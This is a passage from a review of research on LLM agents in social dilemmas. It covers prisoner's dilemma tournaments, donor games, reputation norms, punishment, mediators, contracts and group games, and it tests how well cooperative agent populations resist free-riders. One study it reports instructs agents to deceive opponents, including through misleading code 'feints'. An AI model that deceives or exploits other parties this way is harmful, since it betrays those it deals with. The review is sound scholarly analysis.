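In all these results a program plays the game. Payne and Alloui-Cros instead ran seven tournaments in which the language models chose each move. The models received the payoffs, up to 20 past moves, the chance that the match would end after each round, and the goal of maximising their score. Nobody told them to be cooperative or aggressive.

Each of the first six tournaments had 24 agents, two copies each of Gemini, an OpenAI model and the ten classic strategies. The older models were Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Mini. The seventh tournament had 20 agents, four each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku, a player that moves at random and a "Bayesian" program that estimates its opponent's strategy and plays the best response. Every tournament ran once, for five phases.

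| Tournament | Chance of ending after each round | Gemini cooperates | OpenAI cooperates | Gemini agents in last phase | OpenAI agents in last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 10% | 63% | 81% | 2 | 2 |
| Older models | 25% | 47% | 80% | 2 | 2 |
| Newer models | 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| Newer models | 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| Newer models | 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |
| Newer models, random player returns | 10% | 84% | 87% | 3 | 2 |
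| Three models | 10% | 93% | 96% | 6 | 3 |

A defector took over most of the population in only one tournament, where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round. Gemini defected almost every time and grew from two agents to sixteen. The other eight agents were suspicious Tit-for-Tat players, which also defect in the first round. GPT-4o Mini kept cooperating and had disappeared by the third phase. Of the results in these studies, this comes closest to an invasion by a live model, but Gemini started in a mixture of twelve types rather than a population of cooperators.

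This result is weak evidence about cooperation under more favorable conditions, because the chance of another round was only 25%. With these payoffs, that chance would have to be at least 50% for retaliation to deter a defector.

Cooperative types did well when another round was likely. In the tournament where a random player returned each phase, generous Tit-for-Tat, which sometimes forgives a defection, grew from two agents to four. Suspicious Tit-for-Tat and a strategy that alternates between cooperating and defecting both died out. Cooperation thus survived even though the random player, a crude kind of free-rider, kept returning.

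The models also forgave more in that tournament. After a partner exploited it, GPT-4o Mini cooperated in the next round 23% of the time, up from 16% in the comparable run without the returning player. Gemini's figure rose from 3% to 11%. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as adaptation to a noisier environment. However, the models faced a different mix of opponents, and these rates depend on which opponent exploits them.

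Payne and Alloui-Cros's discussion sometimes disagrees with their population tables. They write that Gemini finished with four agents in the tournament with the returning random player, but the table shows three. They also write that the older OpenAI model declined in number when matches had a 25% chance of ending, but the table shows no change. With one run per tournament, a difference of one agent means little.

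### Whether providers differ consistently

Zúñiga Bolívar treats these tournaments as independent support for the finding that Gemini models are aggressive and OpenAI models cooperative. But the two studies measured different properties, and a model could have one without the other. GPT-4o Mini cooperated often when it could choose freely, whereas GPT-5.4 Mini's populations ended cooperative largely because the strategies it wrote when asked to be aggressive scored so poorly.

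The pattern also varies within the May study. Under the Default prompt, populations from the equal start ended all aggressive in 2% of runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and in 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One striking contrast in the study, 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash against 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from the aggressive majority, compares Gemini's result under the Prose prompt with Claude's under the Default prompt. The gap is still large when both use the Prose prompt, at 65% against 32%.

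A much broader survey found that the ranking of providers by cooperation rate changes between model generations. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 29%, the same order as in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. Among later small models the order reverses, with GPT-5 Mini at 6% and Gemini 3 Flash at 57%. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time.

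Cooperation rates also differ across studies. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's study, GPT-4o Mini cooperated in at least 87% of its moves. Their matches ended at random, while Affonso's prisoner's dilemma had a known length of ten rounds, and the opponents differed too. A low average may also reflect retaliation against defectors, so we can't use these rates to rank models by how much they free-ride.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its moves up to the ninth round and never in the tenth and last, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. A free-rider that defects only in the last round could therefore exploit a population that behaved like Claude Opus 4.6, whenever agents know the length of the match. Affonso did not run selection, so nobody has measured how far such a free-rider would spread.

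Models from the same country differ as much as models from different countries. Under the Default prompt without noise, an average of 5% of runs from the equal start ended all-aggressive for both the four Western and the four Chinese models. Zúñiga Bolívar tentatively sorts the Chinese models into a resistant pair, Kimi and Qwen, and a vulnerable pair, GLM and DeepSeek. That grouping fits the Default results but does not hold elsewhere. An aggressive majority took over more often with Kimi than with DeepSeek under the Prose prompt (57% against 48%), and with noise Qwen had the most all-aggressive endings of any model from the equal start.

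Differences involving a Western provider may also reflect programming skill, because among the 2026 models only the Chinese ones shared a single coder. The August paper's comparison with the Western models still uses the uncorrected count of nine cooperative combinations out of twelve. The corrected count is ten.

### Populations that mix models

In the three studies with the shared protocol, every population runs on one model, whereas an open market would probably contain several.

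In Payne and Alloui-Cros's seventh tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from four agents to six and Claude 3 Haiku from four to five, while GPT-4o Mini fell to three. After being exploited, Claude cooperated in the next round 63% of the time, GPT-4o Mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Claude was the most forgiving and still gained agents, so forgiveness alone doesn't explain GPT-4o Mini's decline. All three models cooperated in more than 90% of their moves. This was a single run with few agents, and it could easily have gone differently.

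*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six later models in every possible pairing and used replicator dynamics to estimate which would spread. All six always defected in one-shot dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. Repeating the game encouraged cooperation, but this effect weakened sharply when co-players varied. Results from single-model populations may therefore overstate cooperation in mixed ones.

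Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of encouraging cooperation, including repetition. Across the four, cooperation became more common once selection spread the better-earning models. The Gemini 3 models did best overall. But all the models had the same task, and none was chosen as a free-rider, so these results also leave open whether a free-rider designed to exploit a mixed population could invade it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* covers mixtures of more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but in a group game instead of the prisoner's dilemma.

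## Results with reputation, punishment, contracts and readable code

Retaliation works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because the same two agents meet again. Agents that deal mostly with strangers need another way to make free-riding unprofitable. They can share records of past behaviour, give up some of their own payoff to punish free-riders, let a mediator decide for them, sign contracts or show each other their code. Researchers have tested all of these with language models.

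### The Donor Game and image scoring

The Donor Game is the standard model of cooperation between strangers. Each round pairs agents at random and makes one agent in each pair the donor. The donor can give up a payoff c to give the recipient a larger payoff b, or do nothing, so the game is a social dilemma.

Giving can still benefit an agent if it affects how later donors treat that agent. In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a simple rule for this called image scoring. An agent's score rises when it gives and falls when it refuses, and donors give only to recipients with a high enough score. Suppose a donor knows the recipient's score with probability q and gives when it doesn't. A free-rider saves c each time it is the donor, and loses b with probability q each time it is the recipient. If agents play both roles equally often, free-riders do worse than givers as long as qb >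 c. When a gift is worth twice as much to the recipient as the donor gives up, donors have to know the score more than half the time.

Image scoring fails against second-order free-riders, here meaning agents that give to everyone. They can spread by drift when everyone cooperates, and they do even better once some first-order free-riders are present. An image scorer that refuses a free-rider saves c, but the refusal lowers its own score, so it loses b with probability q the next time it is a recipient. The expected loss is larger than the saving because qb > c, which is the same condition that makes free-riding unprofitable.

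### Norms that excuse a justified refusal

The fix is to consider the recipient's reputation when judging the donor. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), Ohtsuki and Iwasa found that exactly eight of the possible rules of this kind are stable and resist invasion by defectors. Under all eight, a donor with a good reputation keeps it after refusing to help a recipient with a bad one. Theorists call such a refusal justified punishment.

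Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) simulated two of these eight norms, simple standing and stern judging, along with image scoring and shunning, in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. Their population of 100 contained agents that always give, agents that never give and agents that give only to those with a good reputation. Agents copied strategies that earned more, a gift was worth five times as much to the recipient as the donor gave up, and all agents shared the same view of each agent's reputation. Under all four norms, a donor is judged good for helping a recipient with a good reputation and bad for refusing. The norms differ in how a donor is judged when the recipient has a bad reputation.

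| Norm | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | good | good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | good | bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 0.24 |

Under simple standing, a second-order free-rider loses c each time it gives to a bad recipient and gains no reputation by doing so. Under stern judging, giving to a bad recipient also earns it a bad reputation, which probably explains much of the gap between the two norms. Under either norm, indiscriminate givers can still spread by drift when there are no bad recipients.

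Pires and colleagues also asked 21 language models to judge donors in 43,200 short scenarios. Nearly all the models agreed on how to judge donors when the recipient had a good reputation. When the recipient had a bad one, most models' judgments fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. GPT-4o's judgments resembled simple standing but sustained little cooperation, because it sometimes approved of donors that had refused a good recipient, which allows ordinary free-riders to be judged good.

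The ranking changes when each agent keeps its own opinion of the others. Under stern judging, an observer who disagrees with a donor about the recipient will condemn the donor for doing what the donor thought was right, so bad reputations multiply. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm fell almost to zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to image scoring, sustained moderate cooperation whether reputations were shared or private, because observers only have to agree on what the donor did. When Pires and colleagues told models to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring. This shift helps when opinions are private but would do harm when reputations are shared, where simple standing does better.

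These models were judges, and the players were simple programs. The results show which free-riders a model's norm would fail to stop if everyone followed it, not how the model itself would play.

### Vallinder and Hughes's experiment

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language models would develop such norms by themselves. They used models from 2024, so the results are dated, but there seems to be no published rerun on models from 2025 or 2026.

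Twelve agents running on the same model started each game with 10 units. Donors could give away any share of their holdings, and the recipient got twice that amount. Roles alternated for twelve rounds. The donor saw what share the recipient had given when it was last a donor, what share the agent it gave to had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. A donor needs about this much information to tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. The richer half of each generation survived into the next. Each model was run five times, for ten generations each time.

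Vallinder and Hughes say they arranged the pairings so that no two agents met twice. This can't be quite right, because the agents strictly alternate between donor and recipient. Each of the twelve can therefore meet only the six in the opposite role, so pairs must repeat within twelve rounds. The repeats probably made little difference, since the published donation prompt includes no record of the donor's own past encounters.

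Average holdings at the end of the game rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell in all five runs with GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable trend, and several of its runs improved before cooperation crashed. Holdings also differed widely in size between models. In their 2025 conference abstract, Vallinder and Hughes plot the runs on axes that go up to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o.

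These scales exaggerate the differences in generosity, because gifts compound. If every agent always gave 10% of its holdings, the average agent would finish with 19 units. At 50% it would finish with 394, at 80% with about 5,400, and at 100% with 30,720.

Claude sustained cooperation in the three runs that began most generously. Agents in the first generation gave 50%, 53% and 54% on average in those runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two where cooperation failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population is bound to collapse if its initial generosity is below some threshold. This is plausible, but with five runs, the two failures would have the two lowest starting points one time in ten by chance.

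In each model's best run, surviving agents were more generous than discarded ones in six generations for Claude and two for GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes conclude from this that the GPT-4o population is not robust to free-riding. But if selection did not depend on generosity, survivors would still be more generous in about half of the generations, so Claude's six generations are no real evidence that its norms protected givers. Vallinder and Hughes themselves call the effect quite weak.

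Shortening the record from three rounds to one reduced Claude's improvement and eliminated Gemini's. With one round, a donor can see that the recipient gave little to another agent, but not whether that agent deserved more. These results fit the theory of justified punishment, but they also fit a simpler explanation that Vallinder and Hughes mention, that a longer record tells agents more about how generous everyone else is. Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not alter the overall pattern for any model.

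These results concern whether cooperation arises, since no experiment put a free-rider into a cooperative population. A mutation bias could also explain the trends. GPT-4o's populations never cooperated much, so a free-rider would have had little to exploit. To test resistance to free-riders, one could freeze the tenth generation of a successful Claude run, replace one agent with a free-rider and continue with exact copying.

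### A free-rider against one evolved strategy

Vallinder and Hughes print a strategy from the tenth generation of a Claude run, which makes a rough version of that test possible on paper. Leaving out some small adjustments, an agent using it gives 62% of its holdings to a recipient with no record. To others it gives

0.76A + 0.19B + 0.05C + 19%, up to a maximum of 89%,

where A is the share that the recipient last gave, and B and C are the shares given by the two agents further back in the chain. If A is below 24%, the donor switches to a harsher formula with a minimum of 25%.

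If everyone uses this strategy, giving soon climbs to 89%. An agent that never gives anything still receives about a quarter of each donor's holdings, but it finishes well behind the others. An agent that always gives 64% finishes about a fifth richer than the others. Under the formula, it receives 0.76 × 64 + 0.24 × 89 + 19 = 89%, the same as everyone else, but it gives away less. It would survive and spread under a rule that keeps the richer half.

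So this strategy stops the crude free-rider but not one that gives somewhat less than its share, and the agents that one gives to receive less as a result. The calculation assumes that the whole population uses the strategy and that the model applies it as written, and neither is certain. But it shows why a tester should try partial free-riders in any game where agents choose how much to give.

### Reputation among newer models

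*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an update of Vallinder and Hughes's study. In its donation game, only the donor and recipient see what the donor did, and the recipient then posts a public message about the donor in one of five graded tones. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the game has no known end, such gossip can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents when γ ≥ c/b. Here γ is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now, c is what the donor gives up, and b is what the recipient gains. They criticise Vallinder and Hughes for using a game of finite length, where self-interested agents have no reason to cooperate in the last round and therefore none in the rounds before it. That reasoning requires agents to know which round is last, and Vallinder and Hughes's agents did not know the game's length.

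In the game with no known end, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never gave anything without gossip, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 8% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 36%. Gossip consistently raised cooperation across the eight models. When Zhu and colleagues introduced persistent defectors, the other agents identified them through negative gossip and gradually stopped helping them. The system also withstood groups of agents that colluded to spread false messages.

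This experiment directly tests cooperation against introduced free-riders, which few studies do. However, the agents adapted only by reflecting on their own experience. Whether the defectors would have spread under selection depends on their total payoff, including what they collected before the others detected them. Zhu and colleagues also found that chat models often cooperated even when it was not in their interest, while reasoning models responded to the incentives. Agents that give regardless of the recipient's record are second-order free-riders, so a population of chat models may look cooperative and still be easy for defectors to invade.

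*CoopEval*, a comparison of mechanisms by Tewolde and colleagues, found much worse results from reputation. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. In the reputation condition, agents changed partners every round and saw the new partner's actions in the last three rounds. The average payoff was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. When agents could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, the average was 0.23.

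Justified punishment requires this extra information, which seemed to help Vallinder and Hughes's older models. The drop from 0.32 to 0.23 is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the information did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

Reputation did so little because the agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. They did punish free-riders, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But a free-rider that could come back under a new name would get better treatment than an agent that had just cooperated, and software agents can probably change names easily. The evolved Claude strategy has the same weakness, since it gives 62% to any newcomer.

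Tewolde and colleagues did not apply selection to the reputation results because an agent's payoff depended on a series of changing partners, so they could not attribute it to one pairing of models.

### Paying to punish

A donor who refuses to help a free-rider keeps the units it would have given. In a second version of the Donor Game, Vallinder and Hughes let donors punish a recipient by spending x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's units.

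Gemini's agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, and their average holdings fell substantially. GPT-4o's agents punished in 1.65%, with little effect on holdings. Claude's agents punished in 0.06%, yet their average holdings seemed to rise. That rate amounts to about four punishments in the 7,200 donor decisions across five runs, which is hardly enough to enforce a norm. The threat of punishment may have raised holdings, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them, or the rise may be luck.

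Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, studied punishment with selection. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B ate in groups of four and split the bill equally. Ordering the budget meal counted as cooperation, and ordering the expensive one as defection. The agents followed one of four strategies, all taken from a 1992 model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson:

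- reluctant cooperators order the expensive meal until someone punishes them, then cooperate for good, and never punish;
- easy-going cooperators always cooperate and never punish;
- cooperator-punishers always cooperate and punish defectors;
- moralists do the same and also punish agents that fail to punish.

After each of ten meals, agents could copy the strategy of a better-off agent, using the imitation rule with β = 1. One starting population of eight had two reluctant cooperators, and the other had three. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues either stated the costs of punishment or had the model generate them.

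| Reluctant cooperators at the start | Costs not stated | Target loses 3, punisher 1 | Target loses 6, punisher 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | They take over by the second meal | They die out; moralists and punishers remain | Moralists take over |
| 3 of 8 | They take over | Moralists take over | They die out; moralists and punishers remain |

When the prompt stated no costs, the free-riders won both times, apparently because the model set penalties too low to outweigh the gain from free-riding. Agents followed their assigned strategies without error, so the payoffs caused the failure. A designer who tells agents to punish free-riders but lets the model set the size of the penalty could end up with no deterrent.

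Each cell of the table is a single simulation. Without selection, this exact pattern of wins and losses would occur about 2% of the time, so the effect of stating the costs is probably real. The six runs provide no evidence on whether a penalty of 6 works better than one of 3.

Punishment stops free-riders when the penalty is larger than what they gain by free-riding, but each punishment also lowers the punisher's payoff. Easy-going cooperators avoid that loss by not punishing, so moralists punish them too. This works only while there are free-riders to punish. Once the free-riders are gone, moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same, and Warnakulasuriya and colleagues saw the shares of these two strategies drift back and forth. Easy-going cooperators would also earn the same, so they could replace the punishers by drift. At least half of the agents were willing to punish from the start,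 so the study can't show whether a few punishers could establish themselves among free-riders.

Punishment can also enforce behavior other than cooperation, as Boyd and Richerson note in the title of their paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Moralists could keep a harmful rule in place just as well as a helpful one.

### Mediators and contracts

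A mediator is a third party that plays for any agent that asks it to, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player that delegates alone. Two players that delegate then get 2 each, while a free-rider that plays for itself and defects gets 1, as does the delegator it meets.

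The invasion margin is therefore 1. The opposite margin is 0, so a lone delegator in a population of free-riders loses nothing by delegating, unlike a lone Tit-for-Tat player. The mediator also stops second-order free-riders. It defects against an agent that cooperates without delegating, so that agent earns 0 against a delegator.

A contract changes the payoffs. If both players agree that a lone defector pays the other 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. In *CoopEval*, a contract takes effect only if every player accepts it. A free-rider can refuse to sign, but if the others then defect as well, it earns only 1 point.

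Tewolde and colleagues had the models propose mediators and contracts, vote on them and play under the winning proposal. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player invests and the other can share the returns or keep them. In the traveler's dilemma, each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. Every combination of models played three times. The table gives average payoffs over all four games, on the scale from 0 for universal defection to 1 for universal cooperation. The last column shows the payoff after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, starting with equal shares of the six models.

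| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, including the partners' partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, selection reduced cooperation. Of the six models, only GPT-4o cooperated to any extent in the unmodified games, and the defectors displaced it. When the games included a mechanism, selection removed models that used it badly. For example, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator even when it was in their interest.

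A free-rider's success can depend heavily on the agents it exploits. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest payoff in the equal mix, but its payoff fell as the population changed, and by the end it was the second-lowest.

The study also reports what each model would earn against the final population, which is a kind of invasion test. Under mediation the residents earned 1.00, while a newcomer running on GPT-4o would earn 0.25, one on Qwen3-30B 0.61 and one on Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning 0.99. But replicator dynamics settle only when no model in the set can earn more than the residents, so the method almost guarantees that the final population resists these six models.

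When contracts are available, a free-rider is most likely to gain through the terms of the agreement. In the equal mix with contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14, more than the payoff from universal cooperation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.56. No outcome in these games gives the group a higher total payoff than universal cooperation, so Gemini's surplus came at the expense of other models. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. An agent that signs unfavourable terms, or keeps cooperating after the other side refuses to sign, lets a free-rider gain at its expense even though a contract is available.

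Many proposals were also faulty. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, delegating was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators, and the rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. The vote usually filtered out the faulty proposals, so one good proposal was often enough. Enforcement in the experiment was free and perfect. Participants in a real market would have to pay someone to run the mediator or collect the payments, and they would all have to trust that party.

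### Programs that read each other

If agents submit programs and each program can read the other's code before play, cooperation is possible even in a single round. The simplest such program cooperates only if the other program is identical to itself. With Axelrod's payoffs, two copies earn 3 each. Against a copy, a defector earns 1 and an unconditional cooperator earns 0, so the program stops both kinds of free-rider. But it also defects against cooperative programs that differ from it by a single character, including an updated version of itself.

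Language models might do better because they can judge what a program does, however it is written. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the class names hidden and 84% with all names scrambled. Models did worse on programs that make random choices. A free-rider could exploit those errors, or it could be counted as cooperative by waiting until the eleventh round to defect.

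The main experiment had three types of agent, all running on Kimi K2:

- payoff maximisers had instructions only to maximise their score;
- cooperative payoff maximisers were to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone;
- deceptive payoff maximisers were to mislead their opponents, including through their code, when that would help.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the agents play two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two when the opponent takes one, so cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. The researchers averaged the payoffs between each pair of agent types over ten runs and put them into the replicator equation.

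In the prisoner's dilemma, the all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers, which were told simply to score as high as possible, replaced both other types from every starting mix. They were therefore a greater threat there than agents told to deceive, and a test that used only "deceptive" free-riders would have missed this threat.

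The readable code may not have contributed much. The agents' programs examined their opponents' code most in the first of the ten cycles and much less afterwards. Instead, the agents adjusted their programs between cycles in response to what had happened. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of Tit-for-Tat, which needs no access to code, so ordinary retaliation may explain the cooperators' resistance in that game. Comparing these runs with runs where the code was hidden would show how much the readable code contributed.

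In the Coin Game the programs grew more complicated, and readable code did not protect the cooperators. Deceptive agents also wrote feints, code meant mainly to mislead the reader, which the other two types rarely did. Transparency can harm honest agents too. For example, a purchasing agent that has to show its program to a seller reveals the highest price it would accept.

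## Results in groups that share a common good

In a two-player game, an agent can retaliate against a free-rider without hurting anyone else. In a group that shares a common good, the usual way to retaliate is to stop contributing, which hurts every member. Agents often see only the group's total, so they may not know who is free-riding. In the largest test so far, cooperation nearly vanished in groups of 64 but partly survived in groups of four.

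### Three group games

Willis, Zhao and colleagues used three games in which n players choose to cooperate or defect in each of 20 rounds. Players see how many others cooperated but not which ones. In the table, c is the number of cooperators in the group, including the player if it cooperates, and S is the current size of a shared stock.

| Game | A cooperator earns per round | A defector earns per round |
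|---|---|---|
| Public goods (a common fund) | 2c/n | 2c/n + 1 |
| Collective risk (a threshold) | 2 if c is at least n/2, otherwise 0 | 3 if c is at least n/2, otherwise 1 |
| Common pool (a stock that regrows) | S/2n | S/n |

In the public goods game, each contributed unit doubles and the group shares the result equally. In a group of 4, an agent that contributes one unit gets 0.5 back, so it loses 0.5. In a group of 64, it gets back only 0.03 and loses 0.97.

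Retaliation also weakens as the group grows. In a group of 4, if one contributor stops because of a free-rider, the free-rider loses 0.5 per round, which is what it gained by not contributing. In a group of 64, 31 contributors would have to stop to cancel the free-rider's gain, and everyone who kept contributing would lose as much as the free-rider.

The common-pool stock starts at its maximum of 4n. If a harvest leaves R, the next round starts with R + 2R(1 − R/4n), up to the maximum. Half of the stock remains when everyone cooperates, and it regrows completely. If everyone defects, nothing remains and all later payoffs are zero.

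A player that always defects in this game while the others always cooperate earns more in a larger group. In a group of 4, the defector shrinks the stock it depends on. Over 20 rounds it earns 46 points, only slightly more than the 40 that each member of a fully cooperative group earns, and its groupmates earn 23 each. In a group of 64, its effect on the stock is tiny, so it earns 79 and its groupmates earn 39 each.

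### Welfare as the selfish share rises

Willis, Zhao and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each write 512 Collective and 512 Selfish strategies per game. They then mixed each model's two sets in every proportion, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

In the public goods game, welfare collapsed for Claude and GPT when the share of Collective strategies fell to around 40%. GPT's mostly Selfish groups came close to the worst possible result. Gemini's groups did fairly well even when every strategy was Selfish, because its Selfish strategies cooperated much more often than the other models' did.

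Gemini was also the most robust model in the common-pool game with groups of 4, where every mix of its strategies did well. But in groups of 64, its strategies reached only 50% of the possible welfare even when all of them were Collective, so a population like this can fail without any free-riders. Claude's and GPT's all-Collective groups did well at every size.

Groups did best in the collective-risk game when about half their members were Collective, because contributions above the threshold achieve nothing. To do well, Claude groups needed to be about 40% Collective, GPT groups about 45% and Gemini groups about 50%. In mostly Selfish groups, results worsened faster as the groups grew.

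### Selection among 512 users

To add selection, Willis, Zhao and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that ran on one of the three models and had one of the two dispositions. The users played four games per generation and tended to imitate peers with higher payoffs. Each combination of game and group size had 100 runs of 2,000 generations. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations, along with what the efficiency would be if everyone defected.

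| Game | Group size | Welfare efficiency | If everyone defected | Collective share | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 65% | 0% | 40% | Gemini Selfish, 27% |
| Public goods | 64 | 4% | 0% | 11% | GPT Selfish, 65% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 57% | 14% | 18% | GPT Selfish, 38% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 23% | 24% | 9% | GPT Selfish, 80% |
| Common pool | 4 | 91% | 0% | 56% | Gemini Collective, 43% |
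| Common pool | 64 | 15% | 0% | 19% | Claude Selfish, 38% |

In groups of 64, agents in the collective-risk game earned about 0.97 points per round, slightly less than the 1 point they would have earned if nobody had contributed. A few agents still contributed, but not enough to reach the threshold.

Cooperation held up better in small groups than in large ones, but selection favoured Collective agents only in the common-pool game with groups of 4. Only there did their share exceed 50%, the average expected without selection.

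### Why small groups help

Willis, Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to group selection. A small group is more likely to consist entirely of Collective agents, and if such groups do much better than others, users will copy their members.

For example, suppose strict cooperators contribute to the common fund until someone defects, then never contribute again. If they make up 90% of a large population that forms groups at random, 66% of groups of 4 contain no defectors, compared with 0.1% of groups of 64. Over 20 rounds, strict cooperators earn more than unconditional defectors once they exceed 30% of the population in groups of 4, or 95% in groups of 64. Increasing the group size from 4 to 64 therefore lowers the invasion threshold for free-riders from 70% to 5%.

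The small-group advantage doesn't seem to depend on a few agents getting good groupmates by luck. Willis, Zhao and colleagues raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which averages out most of that luck, and the Collective share in the public goods game with groups of 4 stayed at 40%.

More tolerant cooperators avoid the collapse that a single defector causes among strict ones, but they let the defector profit. For each model, Willis, Zhao and colleagues print the public goods strategy closest to its average Collective behaviour. All three strategies keep contributing when one groupmate defects. Against any of them, an unconditional defector earns 50 points over 20 rounds in a group of 4 and 59 in a group of 64, while members of fully cooperative groups earn 40. A lone defector could therefore invade a population that used only one of these strategies, even in small groups.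 This result does not cover the other 1,533 Collective strategies for that game, some of which may be stricter.

The selection runs can't show whether a cooperative population resists a lone free-rider, because they start with mixed populations and mutation keeps adding both dispositions.

### How over-cooperation invites free-riders

If all four players contribute in the collective-risk game, each earns 2. One or even two of them can stop contributing and earn 3 without hurting anyone, because the remaining contributors still meet the threshold. Collective strategies tend to contribute more than necessary, which lets others free-ride.

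Once only half the group contributes, a contributor who stops gets 1 instead of 2, because the group misses the threshold. But users who imitate peers with higher payoffs see only that free-riders get 3 and contributors get 2, so they copy the free-riders and the group fails.

In groups of 4, Selfish strategies must often have contributed, so the result was better than their label implies. Efficiency was 57%. With a Collective share of 18%, it would have been about 21% if Collective agents had always contributed and Selfish ones never had.

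### The effect of selection strength

Stronger selection made large groups even less cooperative. As the selection strength β rose from 0.25 to 4 in groups of 64, the Collective share fell from 23% to 4% in the public goods game, from 24% to 3% in the collective-risk game and from 36% to 6% in the common-pool game. Efficiency fell from 19% to 1% in the public goods game and from 24% to 8% in the common-pool game. It hardly changed in the collective-risk game, where these groups already missed the threshold under weak selection.

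Groups of 4 responded less regularly to stronger selection. In the collective-risk game, their Collective share fell from 26% to 18%, then rose to 24%, mainly because GPT's Collective strategies spread under the strongest selection. Efficiency fell from 67% to 57% and then to 56%. At all three selection strengths, groups of 64 had lower welfare than groups of 4 in every game.

### Models that cooperate by default

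In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), Huynh and colleagues had models choose every move in a different collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, everyone loses it with probability p. Everyone sees what each player contributed.

An equal split of the target is 20 units each. When p is below one-half, the group does best on average if nobody contributes. When p is above one-half, it does best on average by reaching exactly 120. A player that contributes less than its groupmates keeps more than they do, unless the whole group loses everything.

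Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models, including games between copies of one model and games in which one model joined five scripted players.

| Model | Paid when p was zero, among copies | Games reaching the target, all risk levels | Paid beside five players who never paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 8.5 |
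| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 29.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 30.7 |

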